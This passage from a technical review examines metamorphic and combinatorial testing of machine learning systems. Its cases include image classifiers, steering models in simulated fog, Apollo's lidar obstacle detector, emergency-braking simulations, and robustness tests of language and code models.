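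| Program | Planted faults | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, first experiment | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Naive Bayes | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Support vector machine | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| ResNet-32 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Nearest neighbours, larger experiment | 709 | 105 | 15% |

The results in the table are now mostly of historical interest because the programs are tiny by current standards. Testing the relations that require retraining would also take a lot of computing for a large model. Even with a tenth of the usual images, each ResNet training run took about ten hours on an ordinary processor, and the whole study used 163 days of computing.

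Dwarakanath and colleagues avoided graphics processors because results on them varied between identical runs, even with a fixed random seed. *Improving the Confidence of Machine Learning Models Through Improved Software Testing Approaches* (ur Rehman, 2022) handles such variation by using statistical tests to compare distributions of outputs. The tests use a 5% significance level, so they have a built-in false-alarm rate. ur Rehman proposes seven relations for an X-ray image classifier. If all seven hold exactly and the tests are independent, a program without faults will still fail at least one about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷).

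### Correct code can produce an unsuitable model

Dwarakanath and colleagues list four reasons why a classifier may give a wrong answer: deficient training data, a poor architecture, a wrongly learned function, or a fault in the code. Their relations are meant to detect only faults in the code, so a pedestrian detector trained without images of fog can still satisfy the colour-swap relation.

Xie and colleagues' data show that correct code can still make inaccurate predictions. They ran the original classifiers and the faulty versions on simulated biological data with five equally common labels. When the data contained no information about the labels, the original nearest-neighbour program, which had violated none of the relations, was wrong 80% of the time, no better than guessing.

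Some faults also broke metamorphic relations while barely changing accuracy. A nearest-neighbour program should calculate distance by adding up the squared differences for all features, but one planted fault made it keep only the last feature's difference. When the labels were easy to tell apart, this version was wrong only 1.55% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the original. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect it. Reordering the features exposed the fault because a different feature then came last. The fault that broke only two relations left the average error rate unchanged to two decimal places.

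Metamorphic relations derived from an algorithm are useful for finding code faults that an accuracy test misses. Their detection rates don't apply to the weather and brightness relations used on a trained pedestrian detector, because code changes such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign can't produce a representative sample of the detector's unsuitable behaviours.

### How often the changed picture is wrong

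Relations for trained models also cause more false alarms because they depend on what a person can still recognize in the altered input. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A digitally altered dog may look unrealistic but still be valid. A 5 altered into a clear 6 is also valid, but the expected label of 5 is now wrong.

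The study examined five programs that alter or generate pictures until a classifier makes a mistake. Like an invariance test, these programs rely on the assumption that the original label still applies, so each picture they produce is effectively a reported violation. Each program made 100 pictures of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers. All but DeepJanus also made 20 pictures based on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The digit and house-number pictures were all supposed to show a 5, and the ImageNet pictures a pizza.

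Two people recruited online labelled each picture or marked it as invalid, and 220 people took part in total. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of valid pictures, and the second is the share of those valid pictures that kept their original label:

| Program | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
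| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of reported errors that were real. For DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, the estimate was 99% on handwritten digits but only 48% on house numbers. Sinvad, which alters a compressed description of a picture and then rebuilds the picture from it, made convincing house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5. By the same estimate, fewer than one in ten of its reported errors on these images were real.

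These figures exclude pictures on which the two people disagreed about validity. They agreed on 93% to 99% of the handwritten digits, depending on the program, but only 68% to 76% of the house numbers. The disputed pictures were probably the worst ones, so the true false-alarm rates for house numbers may well be higher. The ImageNet samples are very small. The two people agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 pictures, so its 60% is 6 out of 10 pictures.

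Agreement of 93% on a set of mostly valid pictures is weak evidence that people can recognize the invalid ones. If two people each answered "valid" 96% of the time without looking at the pictures, they would agree 92% of the time.

### Automatic validators

Checking every picture by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained an autoencoder on the same pictures as the classifier. An autoencoder reconstructs pictures like those it was trained on well and others badly, so they rejected any picture whose reconstruction score fell below a threshold.

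By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from three generators were invalid. The tests covered eight networks, four for handwritten digits and four for house numbers. One generator, DeepConcolic, produced no valid tests. DeepXplore's results depended heavily on the network and the change made to the image. Its brightness change produced 94% and 63% invalid tests for two of the digit networks but less than 1% for the other two.

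Dola and colleagues set the threshold using pictures of clothing as invalid examples for the digit task. The validator misclassified fewer than 2% of the digits and clothes, but telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than deciding whether an altered digit is still legible.

Riccio and Tonella compared this validator with people. Over all the tasks, it and a second validator agreed with people 78% of the time on average. But on handwritten digits from DeepXplore, the validator of Dola and colleagues usually disagreed with them. It rejected 65 of the 75 pictures that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. DeepXplore often turns a digit's black background slightly grey, which hardly bothers people but is unlike anything in the training data.

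The 42% is therefore better read as the share of tests that look unfamiliar to an autoencoder than as a false-alarm rate. Rejecting unfamiliar pictures could remove useful tests, since one purpose of testing is to see how a model handles conditions missing from its training data. The validators also don't check whether the label has changed, and both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers.

Dola and colleagues also built their validator into DeepXplore's search, which produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. They used the same validator to decide which tests were valid, so the increase shows that the search can satisfy the validator but doesn't show that people would accept the tests. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) says that tests of this kind may find more meaningful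 faults but cannot guarantee safety.

### Auditing the violations

Since the false-alarm rate varies so much, testers need to measure it for their own tests. Suppose a company darkens 1,000 street pictures and the pedestrian detector violates the relation on 80 of them. If someone examines the 80 and finds that the pedestrian is no longer visible in 20, 60 violations remain and the reported rate falls from 8% to 6%.

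Suppose instead that the company examines a random 40 of the 80 and finds ten invalid. The best estimate is still 60 genuine violations, but it now has sampling error. With N violations, an audit of n and an invalid share p, the standard error of the estimated count is approximately

N × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The last factor shrinks to zero as the audit approaches the full set. Here the standard error is 80 × 0.068 × 0.71, or about 3.9, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% interval:

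| Violations audited | Found invalid | Estimated genuine violations | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 60 | 47 to 73 |
| 40 | 10 | 60 | 52 to 68 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | no sampling error |

These intervals describe the 1,000 pairs the company tested. For similar pictures in general, even the full audit narrows the violation rate to a range of about 4.5% to 7.5%.

Disagreement between auditors can matter more than the sample size. Suppose two people examine all 80 violations and agree on 60, about the same rate as for the house numbers. If they judge 15 of those 60 invalid and 45 genuine, the number of genuine violations could be anywhere from 45 to 65, depending on the 20 they dispute. Examining more pictures won't narrow that range, but a clearer rule for what counts as visible might.

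Auditing only the violations also leaves the 920 passing pairs unchecked. If the pedestrian is invisible in 46 of those as well, only 934 pairs were valid tests, and the violation rate is 60/934, or 6.4%. The company should audit some of the passing pairs too, particularly if it wants to estimate q, the share of changes that alter the correct answer, for the error bounds.

The same audit works for language models, but the auditor has to look for a different problem, fluent paraphrases that change the meaning. For example, "the tenant may leave after a year" might become "the tenant must leave after a year". Checking only that the new text reads naturally would miss this, much as the automatic validators missed Sinvad's changed digits. The task matters as well, since swapping country names is harmless in a sentiment test but not in a question about a country's capital. The auditor therefore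 needs to read both texts alongside the task. False-alarm rates measured on pictures don't predict the rates for text.

### Mild and strong changes

Smaller changes can reduce false alarms, but they also make the test easier to pass. Riccio and Tonella point out that small changes to existing pictures may leave many other valid inputs untested. Slight pixel noise of the kind DLFuzz adds is also rare in the real world unless the camera is faulty, so they consider it more relevant to security than to ordinary performance. Their study doesn't measure how much less the milder methods detect, because each program could run until it produced the required number of failures.

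Suppose the company tries three levels of darkening on the same 1,000 pictures and audits every violation. The numbers below are invented to show a plausible pattern:

| Darkening | Violations | Invalid | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Strong | 300 | 230 | 70 |

The medium setting reveals 41 more genuine failures than the mild one, but requires examining 60 more pictures. The strong setting reveals only 10 more than the medium one and requires examining another 220 pictures. The violation rate alone would make the strongest setting look like the best test by far.

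The share of false alarms can also rise because the model has improved. A program that keeps altering a picture until the model fails has to alter it more if the model is robust, and eventually a person couldn't recognize the picture either. This may partly explain why DeepXplore's brightness change produced almost no invalid tests for some networks and mostly invalid tests for others.

A picture taken at noon can be darkened much more than one taken at dusk before the pedestrian disappears, so no single setting suits every picture. The company could instead darken each picture until the contrast between the pedestrian and the background falls to a fixed minimum. Most of the doubtful cases should then be close to that minimum, so an auditor's time is best used checking pictures there.

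## Tests of vision and driving systems

Researchers have applied both methods to steering models, obstacle detectors and emergency-braking systems, and found thousands of failures. Several of these systems date from 2016 to 2018, so their failure rates are out of date, but the problems of interpreting such rates also apply to newer systems.

### Fog and rain on steering models

Tian and colleagues tested three steering models that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest at Udacity, an online school. Each model turns camera pictures into a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. The researchers altered the pictures in nine ways, from changes in brightness to Photoshop effects that imitate fog and rain. They compared the model's angle for each altered picture with the human label for the original, and reported an error when the squared difference exceeded λ times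 the model's mean squared error.

Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation, but it requires a label for every picture. A model that steers badly on the original picture may therefore fail the test even if adding fog doesn't change its steering.

With λ at 5, they counted 6,339 errors:

| Change | Chauffeur (3rd) | Epoch (6th) | Rambo (2nd) | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
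| Simple changes, such as blur or brightness | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Combinations that raise neuron coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

Rambo's errors in fog make up 65% of the total, so the total mostly reflects one model's errors under one filter. Epoch placed lowest of the three models but made the fewest errors, perhaps because its mean squared error was twice Rambo's, which gave it a wider tolerance.

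The size of the tolerance in degrees is unclear. The models scale their angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. Tian and colleagues give Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, which allows an error of 25 × √(5 × 0.06), or 13.7 degrees. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues give 0.06 as the same model's root mean squared error, which would reduce the limit to 3.4 degrees. The two reports can't both be right for the same pictures, and the discrepancy matters because an error of 4 degrees is much less alarming than one of 14.

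Among the simple changes, Tian and colleagues counted errors only from changes that raised or lowered the model's mean squared error by at most 0.03. They meant this filter to exclude changes such as a 30-degree rotation, which can alter the correct steering angle. But it also excludes any change that the model handles badly on most pictures, which is the kind of weakness a tester most wants to find. Raising the limit to 0.05 nearly doubled the error count, from 330 to 641.

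The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them (2%) to be false alarms, though they call this check subjective and approximate. They were judging whether the model's steering was safe, so a picture could pass without resembling real fog. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. *DeepRoad* replaced them with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures that resemble real ones, and used it to add snow and heavy rain. Its pictures look more natural, but they are still guesses about what a camera would have recorded on that road in that weather.

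Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on two thirds of the foggy and rainy images. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Since the training and test images came from the same recording and filters, the improvement shows that the model learned to cope with the filters. Testing whether it learned anything more would require driving through real fog.

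### Apollo's obstacle detectors

Several groups have tested Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. A 2018 test involved its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. According to Baidu's documentation, Apollo first discards points outside a region of interest, which covers the road and its junctions. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles such as cars and pedestrians.

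The testers scattered a few random points outside the region of interest, as dust or sensor noise might. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo found before and O′ the set it found afterwards, the metamorphic relation is

O ⊆ O′

Under this relation, no obstacle may disappear. For convenience, the testers compared only the number of obstacles and counted a violation when the number fell. This check is more lenient than the relation because it misses cases in which a pedestrian disappears and a false obstacle appears elsewhere.

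They took 1,000 frames for each row of the table from a recording that Baidu had made one morning in September 2017:

| Points added | Pairs tested | Pairs that lost an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition increased the total by less than 1%. Neural networks can give slightly different outputs on identical runs, but that variation would not grow with the number of added points, so the added points probably caused most of the violations.

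This relation is stronger evidence than the fog test because it follows from the documentation. If the software discards every point outside the region, the network receives the same input both times, so no obstacle should disappear. A violation means that the software doesn't work as described, and nobody has to judge whether a picture looks realistic. Baidu's developers confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on altered data. That might make the network less sensitive, but it would not explain how those points affected the result.

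The test did not include the later stage that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, so the car may still plan around a pedestrian who goes undetected in one frame. The rates also come from a single morning's drive.

Later tests found similar weaknesses. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) examined five lidar detectors, including Apollo's, and found that removing just two points from the lidar data could noticeably reduce detection performance. The errors carried over into predictions of where other road users would go. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023), Zhang, Towey and colleagues found that Apollo's camera software detected obstacles inconsistently when the brightness of parts of a scene changed.

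Metamorphic relations can also help sort failures found by another method. In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) tested Apollo in unexpected situations, then used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. A false alarm can occur when, for example, a randomly generated situation puts another car so close that no driver could avoid hitting it. Han and Zhou recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures.

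The lidar relation needs a list of obstacles to compare. An end-to-end driving model, which goes straight from sensor data to steering and braking, may not produce one. A tester could instead require that the extra points leave the planned path almost unchanged, but would then have to choose a tolerance, as Tian and colleagues did.

### A covering array with an optimiser

Tests on single images can't show whether an error leads to a crash. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues therefore built Sim-ATAV, a tool that runs a complete but simple driving system in a simulator. A neural network finds cars and pedestrians in simulated camera images, and a controller brakes or steers away when it predicts a collision. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses most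 of the road and then turns back.

Thirteen factors take values from short lists: the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three are continuous: the starting positions of the test car and one parked car, and the pedestrian's walking speed. With four values for each continuous factor, there are 31.25 billion possible scenarios. A covering array of 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs of values.

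Each simulation produces a score based on the distance between the car and the nearest object it might hit. The score is positive if the car avoids a collision, negative if it doesn't, and close to zero for a near miss or a collision at very low speed. Sim-ATAV takes the array tests with scores closest to zero and keeps their colours and car models fixed. An optimiser then adjusts the positions and walking speed using simulated annealing, which tries random changes, keeps those that improve the score, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

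Optimisers and covering arrays suit different factors. An optimiser works best when a small change to the input makes a small change to the score. This is often true of walking speed, but there is no small step from one car model to another. A covering array handles a list of car models well, but it tries only four walking speeds, and the collision may happen at a speed between two of them. Tuncali and colleagues also expected the array to help when nobody could guess which colour combinations would confuse the detector.

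The researchers compared three methods in 20 trials of 200 simulations each. On average, the array with simulated annealing came closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, followed by the array with random values for the continuous factors, and then by purely random testing. Ordinary crashes were so easy to cause with this simple controller that the researchers looked only for borderline cases, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds the most faults.

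*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* reports that, in a similar scenario, 67 of 195 tests from a covering array ended in a collision. Simulated annealing found five more collisions in up to 300 further simulations, but its task was harder because it started only from cases that had passed.

The same 195 tests also produced 67 violations of a second rule, which forbids a collision shortly after a period in which the system fails to detect a visible object or badly misjudges its position. Every violation includes a collision, and there were 67 collisions in total, so poor detection preceded all of them. According to the paper, this order of events suggests a link but does not prove that the detection errors caused the crashes.

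### Covering arrays, search and random tests compared

*ComOpT* (2021) also combines combinatorial testing with optimisation. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the approaches on two prototypes of an emergency-braking system in an industrial simulator. The scenarios contained up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, one crossing from the right and one from the left.

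The pairwise array had 978 tests. The researchers ran a genetic search ten times with about the same number of tests, and random testing ten times with exactly that number. The search scores each scenario by how close the car comes to a collision, then combines and alters the most dangerous ones. They also ran a 3-way array of 21,418 tests. The table shows which kinds of crash each method found:

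| System and crash | Search, runs out of 10 | Random, runs out of 10 | Pairwise array | 3-way array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: vehicle ahead | 2 | 1 | missed | found |
| First: right-hand pedestrian, front or side | 10 | 10 | found | found |
| First: left-hand pedestrian, front | 3 | 5 | found | found |
| First: left-hand pedestrian, side | 8 | 2 | found | found |
| Second: vehicle ahead | 10 | 10 | found | found |
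| Second: right-hand pedestrian, front or side | 10 | 10 | found | found |
| Second: left-hand pedestrian, front | 0 | 0 | found | found |
| Second: left-hand pedestrian, side | 4 | 1 | found | found |

The 3-way array found every kind of crash in both systems, but it had more than twice as many tests as the ten random runs combined. On the first system, the ten random runs together also found every kind, and a single search run did so with 1,005 tests. The pairwise array missed crashes into the vehicle ahead, which occurred in only two of the 3-way array's 21,418 tests.

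The second system provides better evidence for combinatorial testing. None of the 9,780 random tests or 9,417 search tests caused a front collision with the left-hand pedestrian, but 286 tests in the 3-way array did, or 1.3%. At that rate, the random tests should have caused about 130. Random generation and the 3-way array must therefore have produced very different mixtures of scenarios, perhaps because the random generator discarded invalid tests, which made some valid combinations rare. Only one of the 978 tests in the pairwise array caused this collision. Klück and colleagues ran only one such array, so another might have missed it.

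The search caused by far the most crashes. About 20% of its tests failed on the first system and 42% on the second, compared with about 4% of random tests on each. But it repeatedly produced the kinds of crash that were easiest to cause, and covered only about 75% of the valid pairs, compared with 80% for random testing. Sorokin (2024) reports that NSGA-II, a widely used search algorithm, was no better than random testing at covering the inputs that reveal failures, even after changes that made its tests more diverse.

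The 3-way array is guaranteed to produce a crash only if three or fewer listed values always cause it, so Klück and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that it covers all these crash types. Crash types also differ from faults, because two collisions with the same pedestrian may have different causes. Both systems perform the same function, so the methods may rank differently for other functions, such as lane changes.

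NIST also lists *Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which judged tests by their ability to find planted faults instead of types of crash. Choosing scenarios by interaction coverage significantly reduced testing effort without making the tests worse at finding those faults.

### Combinations of image changes

The methods can also divide the work between them, with a covering array choosing combinations of image changes and a metamorphic relation judging the outputs. Suppose the pedestrian detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence score is at least 0.5. A tester can darken a picture or not, blur it slightly or not, and rotate it by 3 degrees or not. The pedestrian stays visible throughout, so the detector should always report one. The scores below are invented:

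| Darker | Blurred | Rotated | Score | Pedestrian reported | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.80 | yes | both sets |
| yes | no | no | 0.62 | yes | single changes |
| no | yes | no | 0.64 | yes | single changes |
| no | no | yes | 0.75 | yes | single changes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.46 | no | pairwise array |
| yes | no | yes | 0.57 | yes | pairwise array |
| no | yes | yes | 0.59 | yes | pairwise array |

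A tester who tries one change at a time sees the detector pass all three tests. The pairwise array also needs only three changed pictures, but it shows that the detector misses the pedestrian when the picture is both darker and blurred.

This failure doesn't mean that darkness and blur reinforce each other. Darkness lowers the score by 0.18 and blur by 0.16, and together they lower it by exactly the sum, 0.34, which happens to take it below 0.5. To check for a true interaction, the tester can calculate

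s(both) − s(dark) − s(blurred) + s(original) = 0.46 − 0.62 − 0.64 + 0.80 = 0

A negative result would mean that the two changes do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. This calculation needs the scores from single-change tests, so the pairwise array is best used alongside those tests. The array also leaves out the picture with all three changes.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this design on three Udacity steering models, two of which Tian and colleagues had also tested. For each original picture, they applied every change separately and kept those that moved the model's steering angle by no more than a threshold. They then built a pairwise array from the remaining changes and applied each combination to the picture. If the correct angle should have stayed the same, they reported an inconsistency whenever the model's angle moved by more than the threshold. If the correct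 angle might have changed, they compared the outputs of several models instead.

For one original picture, the array contained 121 tests. The Autumn model was inconsistent on 29 of them (24%) and the Chauffeur model on 95 (79%). The researchers had already removed the changes that caused failures on their own, so these failures come from combinations that testing each change alone would have missed. However, each test assigns a value to every remaining change, so a picture may undergo many changes at once, and some failures may reflect the total distortion more than any particular pair of changes.

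The first step can also hide real failures. To avoid false alarms, Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat a change as invalid if it moves the model's answer too far, which in their example removes rotations of 8 and 10 degrees. But if a model steers off the road after a small rotation that shouldn't matter, this step removes the evidence. It would be safer to have a person decide which changes are valid and to report single-change failures separately.

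Testers also need to inspect the combinations of changes that fail, even if they have approved each change separately. A pedestrian may be visible in a darkened picture and in a blurred one but invisible in a picture that is both dark and blurred.

### From simulation to real roads

Tian and colleagues tested only on altered pictures, while Tuncali and colleagues and Klück and colleagues tested only in simulation. The software did fail on those inputs, but none of these experiments measured how many of the failures would recur on a road.

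In 2018, eight days after the lidar testers reported the Apollo fault to Baidu, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car carried the same type of lidar sensor but ran Uber's own software, so the crash isn't evidence that the Apollo fault occurs on real roads.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) note in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* that the same test can end differently in two simulators, for instance because they model physics differently, and sometimes even in repeated runs of one simulator. Their approach, MultiSim, searches for failures with several simulators. A crash that occurs in all of them is less likely to be caused by a quirk of one simulator, though they could all share a simplification, such as leaving out headlight reflections on wet roads.

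A model's failure rate on separate images sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the car's crash rate. The car can often recover from an error on a single image, but a small error may also put it in a position where the next image is unlike anything in the training data.

A direct comparison is feasible for emergency braking. Klück and colleagues took their scenarios from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, whose tests also run on proving grounds with dummy pedestrians. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 scenarios, of which 100 end in a crash. It rebuilds 20 of the crashes on a track, along with 20 of the 900 scenarios that passed, choosing both at random. The numbers are again invented:

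| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Rebuilt on the track | Crashes on the track | Estimated crashes if all were rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 100 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
| No crash | 900 | 20 | 1 | 45 |

Three quarters of the simulated crashes recur on the track, but by this estimate the simulator missed 45 of the 120 scenarios that would end in a crash there. The figure of 45 is based on a single crash, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 220, so the team should spend most of its remaining track time on scenarios that passed in simulation.

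## Tests of language and code models

A metamorphic test of a steering model compares two angles, but a language model can give the same correct answer in many different words, so the tester needs a way to decide whether two answers agree. The model may also answer differently when given the same input text, or prompt, twice, and a small change in wording can change the prompt's meaning.

For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, chose 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models: the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relationship between two things in a text. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation,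 from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, but people who inspected a sample of the violations judged only 62% of them genuine.

### Agreement and meaning

For free-text answers, Cho and colleagues used the semantic similarity measure mentioned earlier. After inspecting preliminary results, they set its thresholds to keep 75% of the genuine violations, giving up the rest in exchange for fewer false alarms. Even so, the measure often wrongly flagged two ways of saying "the answer is unknown" as inconsistent.

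Keeping the meaning of a prompt fixed is also hard. Cho and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed only the text it applied to. A simple program made some of the changes, such as typing errors, but Hermes 2, one of the models under test, wrote the paraphrases. The researchers did not formally check how well Hermes 2 rewrote texts.

Strict rules can preserve an input's meaning if the changes are small. In tests of models that answer questions about pictures, *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) added typing errors and similar noise to the questions. Its program never altered numbers, negations, question words or any word shorter than four letters. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all kept their meaning. No comparable rule exists for paraphrases, because they replace the words such a rule would protect.

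### Common relations and the expected response

CheckList, the testing tool that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, was a forerunner of this work and already included swapped names and negation. The table gives some of the relations that Cho and colleagues used, with violation rates for the three models together:

| Change to the text | Expected answer | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | same | 10% |
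| Some letters capitalized | same | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | same | 17% |
| Keyboard slips | same | 21% |
| Word replaced by another of the same category | same | 37% |
| Negation added | different | 27% |
| Two things in a one-way relationship swapped | opposite relationship | 80% |

Not every relation applied to all four tasks, so small differences between these rates mean little.

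Swapping a name should leave the sentiment of a text unchanged but can change the correct answer to a question about the text, which may explain part of the 37% in the table. Adding "not" to "The film was good" should reverse the sentiment, but adding it to a remark about the car park should not. Adding an irrelevant sentence can also cause problems if it contains a plausible answer to the question.

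### Random variation

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 90% of runs and "no" in the other 10%, and a paraphrase doesn't affect these proportions. If the tester runs each version once, the two answers differ with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The tester would see a violation 18% of the time, even though the paraphrase has no effect. These violations are still evidence of errors, because "yes" and "no" can't both be correct. But the tester would blame the wording for errors that also occur when the wording stays the same.

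Repeated runs can distinguish the two causes. In this invented example, the tester runs the original and two paraphrases 20 times each:

| Version | "Yes" answers in 20 runs | p-value compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | |
| First paraphrase | 17 | 1.0 |
| Second paraphrase | 9 | 0.006 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. The model responds to the first paraphrase as it does to the original, while the second almost certainly changes its answers. A test set with many pairs needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5% to limit false positives.

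Running everything 20 times takes a lot of compute. A lighter option is to run each original twice, measure how often the two outputs disagree, and compare that rate with the violation rate for the paraphrases. This shows whether the wording matters overall, but not which individual violations come from it.

The data from Cho and colleagues include such a control, because one of their 36 relations leaves the text unchanged. The models violated it in 10% of about 11,000 pairs. Capitalizing letters or adding an irrelevant sentence produced barely more violations than leaving the text unchanged, so those two relations provide little evidence that the models were sensitive to the change. Paraphrases and keyboard slips probably had some effect, but subtracting 10 points from their violation rates is not a safe way to estimate it, because the relations were tested on different mixtures of tasks.

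Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that random variation is not a major concern. They re-ran all 99,099 pairs that had violated a relation until each had ten runs in total. Of these, 62% failed in at least six runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. They didn't re-run the pairs that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run. False alarms, in which a change had accidentally altered the meaning of a text, recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for genuine violations, so repetition did not remove them.

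Wan and Wang designed their check better, re-running every failure of two models along with an equal number of similar tests that had passed. About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% to 0.6% of the passing tests failed on the re-run. However, they had set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness, so Cho and colleagues' results may be closer to what users see.

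*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, finds that existing studies often rely on one run or a few samples, and recommends repeated runs and significance tests. It also warns that companies may change commercial models without fully disclosing the changes, so even a careful result can go out of date.

### Searching for the most damaging relations

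Cho and colleagues applied every relation they had chosen. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) instead used a genetic search to look for small groups of relations that cause many failures while requiring the models to process little text. They started with 240 relations and allowed up to four changes to the same text. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on sentiment analysis and text summarization.

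All four search methods did better than random selection. Three changes kept appearing in the best groups for both models and both tasks: replacing letters with similar-looking digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding random words, and replacing words with synonyms. Combined changes made up only about a third of the relations the searches selected, partly because a few single changes were already very effective.

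To discourage unreadable texts, Hyun and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by the similarity between the original and changed texts. In their example, a relation with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07, while one with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. Combining changes also made the expected answer less clear. If one change preserves the meaning and another reverses it, they used similarity thresholds to decide which expectation applies.

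The study doesn't report an overall violation rate, which would have been misleading because the search selects the relations that cause the most failures. Its results show how badly a model can do under unfavourable changes, but not how often users make those changes.

### A small sentiment study

*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on about 200 sentences. The model's label stayed the same in 100% of cases after synonym replacement, 98.5% after typing errors were added and 96.5% after changes in word order. Adding a negation should have changed the label, but did so in only 28.5% of cases.

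DistilBERT may well handle negation badly, but the negation experiment doesn't measure how badly. A program inserted the negations by template, and one of the resulting sentences begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable". Its sentiment is unclear, so a failure to change the label may not be an error. The paper also lists as violations two negation examples in which the label did change, as the relation requires.

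### Code models

Metamorphic relations for program code have a firmer basis, because the rules of the programming language determine whether a change affects what the program does. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of models that process code for tasks such as finding security flaws or completing unfinished programs. Typical changes rename a variable, replace a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, or insert code that never runs. The program still behaves the same, so a model that found a security flaw before the change should still find it.

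Two programs that behave identically may not have the same correct answer. Renaming the variable "total_price" to "x1" leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but a model that has to describe the program loses a useful clue, as would a human reader. The correct answer can also stay the same when the behaviour changes. Changing the number 5 to 7 may alter what a program calculates, but a model that infers variable types should still identify the variable as a whole number. If the model writes code, the tester can run the two programs it produces on the same inputs and compare the results. Comparing their text is of little use because very different programs can do the same job.

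All 45 studies tested robustness, or whether the model's output stayed stable when the code was changed. None tested fairness, explainability or hallucination, although Asgari and colleagues point out that metamorphic testing could test them. A fairness test might change the programmer's name in a comment and check that the model gives the code the same review.

Asgari and colleagues also call for tests of newer models and for measurements of how natural the changed code looks and how often it compiles. They add that the effect of making several changes at once needs study, and combinatorial testing is well suited to this.

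### Combinatorial designs for prompts

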